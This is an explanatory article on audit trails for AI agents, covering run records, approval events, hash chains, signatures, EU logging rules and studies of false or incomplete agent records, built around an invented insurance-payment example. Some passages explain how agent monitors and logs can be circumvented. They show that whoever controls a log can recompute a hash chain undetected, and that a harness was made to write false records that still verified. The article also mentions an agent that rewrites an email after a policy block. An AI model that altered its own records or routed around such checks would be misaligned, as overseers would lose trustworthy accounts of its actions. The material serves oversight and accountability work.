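# Audit trails for AI agents: reconstructing incidents, detecting unapproved changes in risk, and tracing who contributed what

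## What an audit trail is and what it records

An audit trail is a chronological record of what happened in a system and who made which decisions about it. Organisations keep audit trails so that someone can reconstruct events afterwards. The idea predates AI agents. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one definition of *audit trail* requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation. Even a very long record can fail to meet this standard if it lacks a fact that an investigator needs.

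With ordinary software, an engineer can often make up for a poor record by running the program again on the same input. This works badly for AI agents because language models produce their output partly at random, so the same input may lead to different behaviour. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) lists this randomness among the obstacles to tracing and auditing. Details that weren't recorded at the time may therefore be impossible to recover.

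### Agents, harnesses and run records

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and that may hand work to other agents. The model alone can do none of this. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and nothing more. The software around the model does the rest, and engineers call that software the *harness*. It passes the model its messages, runs the tool calls that the model proposes, and usually writes the record of the run. (An *evaluation harness* is something else: test software that sets a system standard tasks and scores the results.)

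*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four requirements for a harness: it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools for acting on the outside world, decides what enters the model's context, and has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. An auditable record of what happened is optional. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, counts logging every step among the harness's basic jobs. Because a product can meet de Macedo's definition while recording almost nothing, an organisation that buys agents should check what its harness records.

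A *run record* stores the inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and times of one agent's run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the worked example of an agent that does research in a web browser and whose harness records searches, page visits and tool calls. A careful run record also keeps the call the model proposed separate from the call the harness carried out. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) separates them because they can differ when a person or a piece of software can refuse the proposed call before the harness carries it out.

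A hypothetical insurer runs three agents on incoming claims. The intake agent reads the claim, the assessment agent judges it, and the payment agent sends the money. Each run leaves a run record. Even if all three records are perfect, they don't show whether anyone at the insurer agreed that the payment agent may send that much money on its own.

The insurer needs *decision events* for that. These are entries that record a choice by a person or body, such as an approval, a waiver or a refusal, with its scope and reason. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, says each entry should hold the approver's identity and authority, the decision, the time, any modifications, and the information the approver had. That last item is easy to leave out, but it may well be the one an investigator needs most, because approving a payment limit after reading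 a two-line summary is a different decision from approving it after reading the test results.

An *audit trail* for AI agents is a chronological record that links run records and system changes to the people who approved them, and that nobody can change unnoticed.

### Logs, traces, monitors and model cards

Most organisations that run software already have an *application log*, in which a program records its own operation, such as a request arriving, a user signing in or a file not being found. NIST's *audit log* entry describes something close to this, a chronological record of system activities over a given period, and does not mention reconstruction. An application log contains whatever the software emits, whereas an audit record, in the terms of *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, comes with requirements for how long to keep it, who may read it, how to protect it and who is responsible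 for it. Logs also tend to stay with the program that wrote them. This is a large part of the problem described in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), a case study of one multi-agent design. An operator who has only a final answer and a few local logs cannot see how the system reached that answer.

An *observability trace* links the records of one task from every program that handles it, so that engineers can find faults and delays. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such traces, has draft fields for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a span is one step in a trace) cover the agent's name, identifier and version, the model the harness requested, and the model that answered. Recording the text of messages is opt-in. The fields for creating and invoking an agent don't include an approver or a risk class,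 which is reasonable for a debugging tool but makes the trace inadequate for an audit. These details come from the April 2026 draft and may have changed, because OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to another repository.

Some proposals would bring traces closer to what auditors need. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes traces that reconstruct a decision path, the chain of causes behind an action, whereas an ordinary trace follows a request from service to service. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) add in *Traccia* that companies' raw traces lack durability and cryptographic protection. They are describing their own company's product, which is meant to fix this, but the complaint is plausible because a team that keeps traces for debugging has little reason to keep old ones.

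*Live monitoring* differs from an audit trail in when it acts and what information it has. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* compares a live gate, which has the text of the run so far and the proposed action, with a later assessor, who has the completed log and perhaps facts that the agent never had. Only the gate can still stop the action. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that even an organisation with good blocking needs an audit, because a blocked action still needs an explanation and a human override still needs a known origin. The trail should therefore include the monitor's interventions.

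A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that such documents are snapshots. They summarise a model at one release, so even a fully accurate card can be of little use to someone investigating an incident that happened three months later.

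### Two layers that have to meet

An audit trail for agents has two layers. Run records show what the agents did, and the governance record shows what people changed in the system and what they approved.

Either layer can be misleading without the other. A run record can show that the payment agent compared an amount with its limit and stayed within it, but the governance record is needed to show whether anyone with the authority to do so had set that limit. Even a complete file of approvals doesn't show what the system paid out last week. Approvals and handoffs between agents connect the two layers, but Nian and colleagues report that current tools often omit them or represent them poorly, along with retries and fallbacks.

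Joining the layers requires shared identifiers and comparable timestamps. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* treats a deployed system as six parts: the model with its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. A change in any of them may change the runs, so each run record should name the versions in force, and the governance record should gain an entry whenever one of them changes. Changes in the environment are harder to record because it includes the users and the mix of tasks, which shift without anyone's approval. Run records may also lack timestamps. The collections of agent runs that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines have none, so nobody could place those runs before or after an approval.

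*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends choosing what to seal and keep according to risk, because sealing and keeping everything adds cost and noise and can expose private data. Routine messages between agents can stay in local storage and be protected periodically. Calls to outside tools, changes of privilege, human approvals and exceptions to policy may need immediate protection. Some of these events come from the agents and others from the people in charge of them, so even a selective audit trail has to cover both.

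### A framework for capture, storage and use

Ojewale and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, offer a design for the governance layer and its link to technical records. In one of their motivating scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, reviewers need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates it used, and who had approved them. In many organisations these facts exist but are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

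Under one definition, an audit trail is a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions. It links model files, data versions, configurations and evaluations to owners, approvals, waivers and limits of scope. The architecture has three layers, called capture, store and use.

*Emitters* are small pieces of software that attach to tools the organisation already runs. They write an event when a training run starts, a deployment completes, a serving configuration changes or a safety filter triggers. People write events too, which is the clearest difference between the framework and ordinary logging. An *Approval* authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A *RiskWaiver* permits a departure from the standard controls for a limited time or scope. An *Attestation* records a statement, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these decision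 events includes its owner, the rationale or statement, the identifiers of whatever it applies to, any constraints, and references to supporting documents. Decision events go into the same sequence as the emitters' events, so a reader can see whether an approval came before or after a change.

New entries can be added to the store, but existing ones can't be edited. A hash chain, a calculation that links each entry to the one before it, makes later tampering detectable. Companies that refuse to share raw logs can publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few fields that are safe to disclose. This is useful when one company supplies the model and another deploys it, as in the insurer's case.

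An auditor can use the trail to check the chain, filter events by identifier, put the events of one deployment in order, compare two versions, and export the evidence. The trail can also record the export as an event, showing who looked at what.

Every event shares a compact core of fields:

- an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor and the event type;
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment;
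- a free field for details;
- the hash of the previous entry, the hash of this one, and an optional signature.

Sectors can add further rules. A profile for high-risk systems might require an Approval in scope before any deployment counts as complete. An insurer could write the same kind of rule for changes to a payment limit.

The audit trail is a proposal, and an open-source Python library released with the paper implements part of it. The library records training runs, dataset registrations and metadata about requests to a model, and staff can use its command-line tool to approve, waive or attest. Entries go into a plain text file, and a short function rechecks the chain. The library has no built-in encryption or access control. The paper sketches how the trail would help in its bank scenario, but it reports no test in a working organisation. It leaves to future research how auditors would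 use such a trail and whether its existence would change anyone's behaviour. The library is decent evidence that a trail can be built, but the claim that it improves an investigation so far rests only on argument. The paper also concedes that a trail establishes the order of events and not their causes.

The framework also has a gap for agents. Nian and colleagues object that it follows a model from training to monitoring but leaves out what happens during a run, such as tool calls, delegation and retries. The objection is mostly fair. The design does log metadata about requests and responses, with pointers to fuller logs elsewhere, so run records can be linked to it. But no core field identifies a run or the agent that passed a task along, so anyone auditing agents has to add that link.

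### An invented example: the €4,800 claim

The invented insurer keeps a register of its AI systems and gives each a *risk class* of low, medium or high, based on facts such as its model version, tools and permissions, data, users and degree of human review. The insurer counts its three claims agents as one system.

| Date | What happens | Approval event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The insurer approves the system as medium risk; it may pay up to €500 without a person | Yes |
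| 14 April | The insurer raises the limit to €1,000 | None |
| 9 May | The model's provider moves the model name to a new version | None |
| 20 May | Somebody edits the class in the register from medium to low | None |
| 2 June | The insurer raises the limit to €5,000 | None |
| 17 June | The system pays €4,800 on a claim for €480 | None needed under the limit then in force |

On 17 June the intake agent misreads a €480 invoice as €4,800. The assessment agent does not open the invoice, and the payment agent finds the €4,800 within the limit and pays it. Before 2 June, a payment of that size would have gone to a person, though the correct amount would have been paid automatically even under the March approval.

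The four changes would leave different traces. A change to a limit probably survives in some configuration history. On 9 May nobody at the insurer changed anything, and the harness kept requesting the model by the same name. The only sign might be the field that records which model responded, which OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require. The edit of 20 May may have left no trace if the register overwrites old values. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a correction is always a new record that refers to the original, so under that rule the old value, "medium", would still be on record.

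Nian and colleagues hold that three questions follow when an agent does harm: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. At the insurer, the first question is what happened at each step on 17 June between the arrival of the claim and the transfer. The second is when the system went outside its approval, which could be 14 April, when the limit first exceeded €500, or one of the later dates. The third is what each agent contributed to the €4,320 overpayment, given that one misread a number, one failed to check it, and one stayed within its limit.

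## What a record must contain to answer a question

The three questions about the €4,800 payment require different facts, and an organisation has to choose what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and work backwards to the facts needed to support it.

### The five parts of a verdict

They write the verdict as

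$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it took place, $\nu$ is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection on the record itself. Each part depends on one condition.

| Part | Condition | What the insurer needs for 17 June |
|---|---|---|
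| $s$, action | Action recoverability | The transfer, with its amount, recipient and result |
| $c$, context | Lifecycle coverage | Any refusals, retries and handoffs on the same claim |
| $\nu$, compliance | Policy checkability | Every field that the payment rule depends on |
| $r$, responsible party | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the payment agent back to whoever set the task |
| $\sigma$, integrity | Evidence integrity | A seal that reveals later edits, ideally a signature |

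An action can be logged without being recoverable. If the insurer's log records that the payment agent called the transfer tool at a certain time, but omits the amount, the recipient and the bank's reply, nobody can work out from that entry what the call did. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions about which the record holds anything. *Record fidelity* is the share of the necessary fields that the record keeps, averaged over the actions covered. If a transfer needs five fields (tool, time, amount, recipient and reply) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 40%. A dashboard that counts logged events would show the coverage but not the fidelity.

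Lifecycle coverage concerns the steps around an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the record holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent wrote an acceptable message at first or tried again after a refusal. Counting the missing phases doesn't show how much activity went unrecorded, because one phase may have lasted a single step or a thousand. When the record shows no retry, the auditor also can't tell whether none happened or the harness failed to record it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

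Their case for exactly five conditions is informal. Each condition can fail while the others hold, and they argue that other candidates either fall under one of the five, as timeliness does, or only constrain the design, as privacy does. They don't prove that the list is complete or say how high coverage or fidelity should be, and they haven't carried out an audit that applies all five conditions to one deployed system, so for now the list is more useful as a checklist than as a standard.

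### When compliance cannot be decided

Policy checkability is based on Proposition 1, a small formal result about rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The proposition does not cover rules that need judgement, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer".

For a rule $\pi$, let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to apply it, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose entries could supply those fields (there must be at least one). Write $\widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L})$ for the fields about step $s$ that someone can recover from the record $\mathcal{L}$. Then

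$$\exists f \in F_\pi \;\; \forall s \in S_\pi : \; f \notin \widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means "undecidable". In words, if a field that the rule needs is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine compliance from the record, however many events it holds. The proof is very short. A decision requires every field in $F_\pi$, and the relevant entries taken together still lack one.

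The March approval let the insurer's system pay up to €500 on its own, so an auditor might apply the rule that a named person must approve any larger payment. Checking this rule requires each payment's amount and approver. If each payment entry has an approver field, the field for the 17 June payment reads "none", so the payment violates the rule.

Without the approval field, the entry would still show €4,800, the time, the recipient and the bank's confirmation, but it would look the same whether or not a claims manager had approved the transfer. The verdict would change from "violate" to "undecidable", and adding more entries of the same kind wouldn't change it back. A harness should therefore write "none" when no approval took place, because omitting the field leaves open whether there was one.

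The proposition needs a qualification because the fields required depend on the case as well as on the rule. A payment of €300, for example, complies with the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the auditor doesn't need the approver field. "Undecidable" means undecidable from this particular record. The manager's email might still settle the matter, if somebody kept it and the auditor knows to look for it.

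### Searching across months and agents

Even a complete entry is of little use if an investigator can't connect it to others. The insurer's inquiry involves three agents, the history of a payment limit, and an approval from fifteen weeks before the payment.

Connecting these requires stable identifiers for agents, runs, claims and approvals. An agent's identifier should stay the same when the agent restarts. The claim number should appear in all three agents' records so that nobody has to guess which claim the payment was for.

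Records should also hold *versions rather than aliases*. An alias is a name that can point to different things over time, like the model name on 9 May. Each run record therefore needs the version that answered and the payment limit in force.

When one agent hands work to another, the new run should store the identifier of the run that started it. An investigator can then start at the transfer and follow these *parent links* back to the arrival of the claim. Content can also pass between runs without a handoff. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe agents that save text to persistent memory in one run and act on it in another. The records they describe list the identifiers of the content that entered and left each step, so a search can follow content from one run to the next.

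Finally, *approvals belong in the same store* as the run records, or at least in one that the same query can reach. Shah and Kathrotia label each action with the identifier of the approval it relies on, and count how many times agents have used each approval. Without the count, a retry or a restart after a crash could reuse an approval, and each use would look properly authorised.

With all this in place, the insurer could look for payments that no approval covers:

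```
for each payment P in run_records
    where P.system_id = "claims-agents"
      and P.time is between 2 March and 30 June:

    if P.amount is missing, or the store holds no approvals data:
        report P as "undecidable"

    else if there is no approval A in decision_events where
            A.system_id = P.system_id
            and A.time is before P.time
            and A is still in force at P.time
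            and A.scope covers P:
        report P as "unapproved", together with
            P.run_id, P.model_version, P.limit_in_force,
            and every run found by following parent_run_id
            upwards from P.run_id
```

The query returns the €4,800 payment and any others above €500 that no person approved. It must compare each payment with the scope of an approval. Comparing payments with the limit in force would return nothing, because the system never exceeded that limit.

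### What existing records leave out

The literature can make the evidence about working businesses' records look stronger than it is. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Shah and Kathrotia, reports that when researchers replayed agent runs from three public collections through a rule-checking program, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of the 483 in STAC, and 2 of the 571 in R-Judge. All three collections were built to test the safety or security of agents, so the finding doesn't establish that deployed agents' logs have the same gaps.

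Part of the gap comes from how the tests work. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes. As a control, the study looked at τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service runs in which the agent must get confirmation before it changes anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user clearly gave permission before such a change. But these permissions were sentences in a conversation, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools was an approval tool. An approval field is useful only if the process gives a person a chance to approve and something records the approval in that field.

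The study also shows what can happen when a needed field is absent. Its program checked whether actions of certain risky types had prior approval. AgentDojo's runs contained no approvals, so the program flagged every such action. It caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. Under Proposition 1 the right answer would have been "undecidable", but the program assumed that any action without a recorded approval had not been approved.

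In the banking tasks, one extra field let the program check whether a payment's recipient had appeared in earlier account data. With this check, false alarms on transfers fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models, the check removed 75 false alarms and added none.

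*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action. It notes that the harness has all of them available when it calls a tool. The list omits the model version and the parent run, presumably because it is meant for checking actions within a run. Someone investigating several months of runs would have to add both.

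Shah and Kathrotia compared how useful different fields were on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault. Using the full record, a program that followed the links between pieces of content backwards identified the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. The figure was 48.3% without those links and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They designed the record around the same kinds of failure that they then planted, so 98.3% is probably too high. The large drop without the links is better evidence, and it suggests that adding more detail about each call to a log of tool calls would not be enough.

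### A draft format at the IETF

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent records. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, and is not itself a standard. The draft gives its intended status as standards track, but the IETF's status page for the March version lists no intended status and no publication stream. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

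Every record in the draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, agent and session identifiers, the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. One, added since Sharif's March version, shows whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can't prove that any check took place beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry recording the authorisation decision before any money moves, and expects another recording the result afterwards.

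The format would still not meet the insurer's needs. The model identifier is optional, so a conforming log could omit the change of 9 May. An agent that splits its work into parallel sessions must refer to each new session in its own delegation record, but the draft's list of delegation fields includes no field for that reference. An escalation record must identify who received the request, but no mandatory field identifies the person who approved an action. By Proposition 1, a log could conform to the draft and still leave the €500 rule undecidable.

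Other IETF work also appears to be at an early stage. A session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the requirements. Another IETF draft proposes an architecture that links intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which is closer to what is needed to answer the insurer's query.

### What recording costs

AEGIS is a program that intercepts each tool call, scans its contents, applies the organisation's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues measured 1,000 consecutive calls and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The slowest 1% took at least 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the median delay is under 1% of even a one-second response.

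Aojie Yuan and Yue Zhao co-wrote both the AEGIS paper, with Zhiyuan Su, and the paper by Nian and colleagues. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their paper relies on their own tools and would benefit from independent replication. The 8.3-millisecond figure overstates the time that recording alone takes, because it covers the whole check before a call, including a network round trip and the scanning.

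Other measurements suggest that writing an entry takes much less time. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 operations and found medians between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of step. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports an average of about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. That figure comes from one laptop and doesn't cover heavy load. Still, delay looks like a weak reason not to keep records when an agent already waits seconds for its model.

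Storage is a more serious expense. The records in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte. A million runs a day, each with a thousand records, would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting the full text the records point to. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand steps.

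### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. This legal category has its own list of uses and is unrelated to the "low", "medium" and "high" ratings in the insurer's register. The insurer's claims agents may fall outside it, because the insurance entry in the Act's Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies and does not mention paying claims.

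Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

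These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Sharif's draft still gives the old date and places the six-month minimum in Article 12, although the minimum is in Articles 19 and 26(6).

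Meeting the legal minimum wouldn't guarantee that the insurer could answer its questions. Article 12 requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, and for other systems it doesn't require an approver's name. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping records applies to logs that the system generates automatically, so it may not cover an approval that a manager wrote down elsewhere. If the Act did apply to the claims agents, the minimum for the records of 17 June would run out in mid-December, and a claimant might well complain in January.

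### Privacy and erasure

A record that met all five conditions would hold claimants' names, bank details and perhaps medical reports for months. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Nian and colleagues argue that cost and privacy are reasons to design records better, with selective recording, redaction and encryption, rather than to do without them. That seems right, but they concede that they haven't shown which of these methods would leave a record good enough for an audit.

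One method is to store *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from content, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the content. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail and allows only their hashes. Hashing gives weak protection to content that is easy to guess, such as a payment amount, because someone can hash every plausible value until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which prevent such guessing by anyone without the secret key.

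An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent saw, but can't recover the document's contents from it. Under Sharif's draft, the entry for a tool call contains a hash of its parameters, so an auditor who had only the trail couldn't see the €4,800 or compare it with €500.

The readable text therefore has to be stored elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia put it in a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access, and Sharif requires a separate system for any raw data that an organisation needs to retain. The insurer could then use *tiered retention*, keeping amounts, versions, approvals and times for several years but deleting invoices and messages after a few months. After that, it could answer only questions that the remaining fields cover. For agents with lasting memory, however, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original text for as long as anything derived from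 it remains in that memory, which could be much longer than a fixed schedule allows.

Article 17 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased. There are exceptions, for instance where the law requires an organisation to keep the data or where it needs them for a legal claim, so the insurer could probably keep the disputed payment's records while the dispute lasted. For other cases, Sharif proposes replacing the erased entry with a *tombstone* that records when and why it was deleted. The tombstone keeps the original entry's hash so that the rest of the chain can still be checked, and it may also keep a hash of the original content. The draft describes this replacement as removing all personal data, but elsewhere it tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form". Someone who guessed the erased content could use the hash to confirm the guess.

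Erasure also limits any later inquiry. Suppose the insurer deletes the claimant's invoice and keeps the amounts. The trail would still show that the intake agent passed on €4,800, but nobody could use it to prove that the invoice was for €480.

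## Whether a record can be believed

Even if the insurer has erased nothing and its records hold every field an auditor could want, the auditor still has to decide whether to believe them, which depends on three properties. A record is *unchanged* if it is the same today as when the harness wrote it, *complete* if it includes every event relevant to the question, and *true* if the events in it happened as described.

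Any one of these properties can fail while the others hold. A record that leaves out a refused first attempt can be unchanged and true but incomplete. If the harness enters an approval that no manager gave, the record is false even if nobody edits it afterwards. A clerk who later corrects a wrong date changes the record but makes it more accurate. Hash chains and signatures protect only the first property, that the record is unchanged.

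### What a hash chain detects

In a hash chain, the harness stores each entry with a hash that it calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

$$h(i) = H(\text{entry}(i),\ h(i-1))$$

$H$ is a public hash function such as SHA-256, so anyone who has the entries can repeat the calculation, and $h(0)$ is an arbitrary starting value. Here are three entries from 17 June, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

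| $i$ | Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent passes on an amount of €4,800 | 5e1c |
| 2 | Assessment agent accepts the claim without opening the invoice | a907 |
| 3 | Payment agent transfers €4,800 | 31d8 |

Suppose somebody edits the second entry to read "after opening the invoice". An auditor who recalculates its hash gets c44b, which doesn't match the stored a907. The editor could replace a907 with c44b, but the third hash depends on the second, so the auditor would then get 9f20 for the third entry, which doesn't match the stored 31d8.

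However, anyone who controls the whole file can also replace 31d8 with 9f20. Every hash then matches its entry, so the altered chain passes the check. Removing the last entry is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain on their own and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

Both changes can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash, 31d8. A copy in the insurer's own backup helps detect tampering by an intruder, but it does little to reassure a claimant who distrusts the insurer.

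### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the insurer signs the latest hash, an intruder who recalculates the chain can't sign the result without the insurer's private key. The insurer itself can still recalculate the chain and sign the result.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking makes sense when the threat is an intruder, but in a dispute with the record's owner, who holds the copies matters more. An unsigned chain whose latest hash the claimant's lawyer received on 17 June would be better evidence than a signed chain that the insurer could rewrite and sign again.

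*Anchoring* means depositing the latest hash with an outsider, such as a timestamping service or a regulator. An anchor protects only the entries written before it. If the payment agent sends the money at 9:16 and the insurer anchors its log at midnight, the insurer has nearly fifteen hours to rewrite the entry.

Much of this goes back to 1998, when Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that keeps a log and might later be taken over by an attacker. The machine starts with a secret key, which it shares with a trusted computer. It uses the key to authenticate the first entry, hashes it to get the key for the next entry, then destroys the old key, and repeats this for each entry. An attacker who takes over after the hundredth entry finds only the key for the hundred-and-first. The attacker can't reverse the hash to recover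 earlier keys, and so can't forge earlier entries. The trusted computer knows the first key, so it can compute the rest and check the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries, but only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer, and it can't prevent the deletion. They note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection could send each entry to the trusted computer immediately, and an insurer whose agents run on networked servers could probably do that. They also suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes in their logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would also have to rewrite the logs that contain its hashes.

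*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the program that writes the log as untrustworthy from the beginning, rather than assuming the machine is honest until someone attacks it. Each time the program adds an event, it must sign a *commitment*, a hash that fixes the whole log up to that point. Whoever submitted the event passes the commitment to outside auditors, who can demand proof that an old event is still in the log, or that a later commitment extends an earlier one. A program that has gone back and started a second version of the log can't supply the second proof.

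Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree to keep such proofs short. For a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event is present takes about 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. The scheme works only if someone demands the proofs and at least one auditor is honest. It also can't stop a client from submitting bad data, which the log would preserve unchanged.

### Sealed records that are false or incomplete

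Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a seal (a hash chain or signature) guarantees that a record is true. They made a harness called aider produce false records in 28 runs. Fourteen records lacked a reply from the model, and fourteen contained a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified on all 28. This was expected, since the harness hashed whatever it wrote, but it shows that a valid seal does not prove what happened.

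Records can also be incomplete when nobody has interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call has arguments SWE-agent doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Such gaps can mislead an auditor about a run even if every recorded entry is true.

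Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader. One harness, SWE-agent, wrote 31 of the 33, so an organisation has reason to test the harness it uses instead of relying on an average across products.

The team also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of these logs had a checksum that the framework calculates itself.

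A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked only the first model's judgements about other properties of the frameworks, and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80% minimum. Thirteen of the frameworks came from a survey of coding agents, and the audit left out closed-source products, so the finding may not hold for a commercial platform that an insurer would buy.

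### How well readers can check a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a bad record by reading it carefully. They ran fourteen software-repair tasks twice on each of five harnesses, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agents' model. Eight tasks re-created failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. The team later repeated the 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

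Three models and panels of human volunteers then read the records. Each model received one record at a time, with two documents that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes to the code at the end. It had to report what the agent did, what the fault was, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record.

The models also had to quote the passages they relied on, and a fixed rule labelled each passage by its author. A quotation counted as *corroborated* if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. It counted as *witnessed* only if someone outside the harness had written it. The models also labelled their own quotations, so their labels could be compared with the rule's.

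| Reader | Names the fault | Corroborated, by the rule | Corroborated, by the reader's own labels | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panels | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

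The records clearly helped. Given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. The exact rates with the records depend on which model grades the answers, and the strictest of the three graders put them at 72%, 49% and 59%.

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18, 55 and 46 points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and it was 30. The labelling rule was, if anything, probably too generous. Volunteers agreed with it on 82 of 100 quotations and were mostly stricter when they disagreed about the author. Only 16% to 22% of quotations were witnessed, but this is partly a result of the design, because only the two added documents came from outside the harness.

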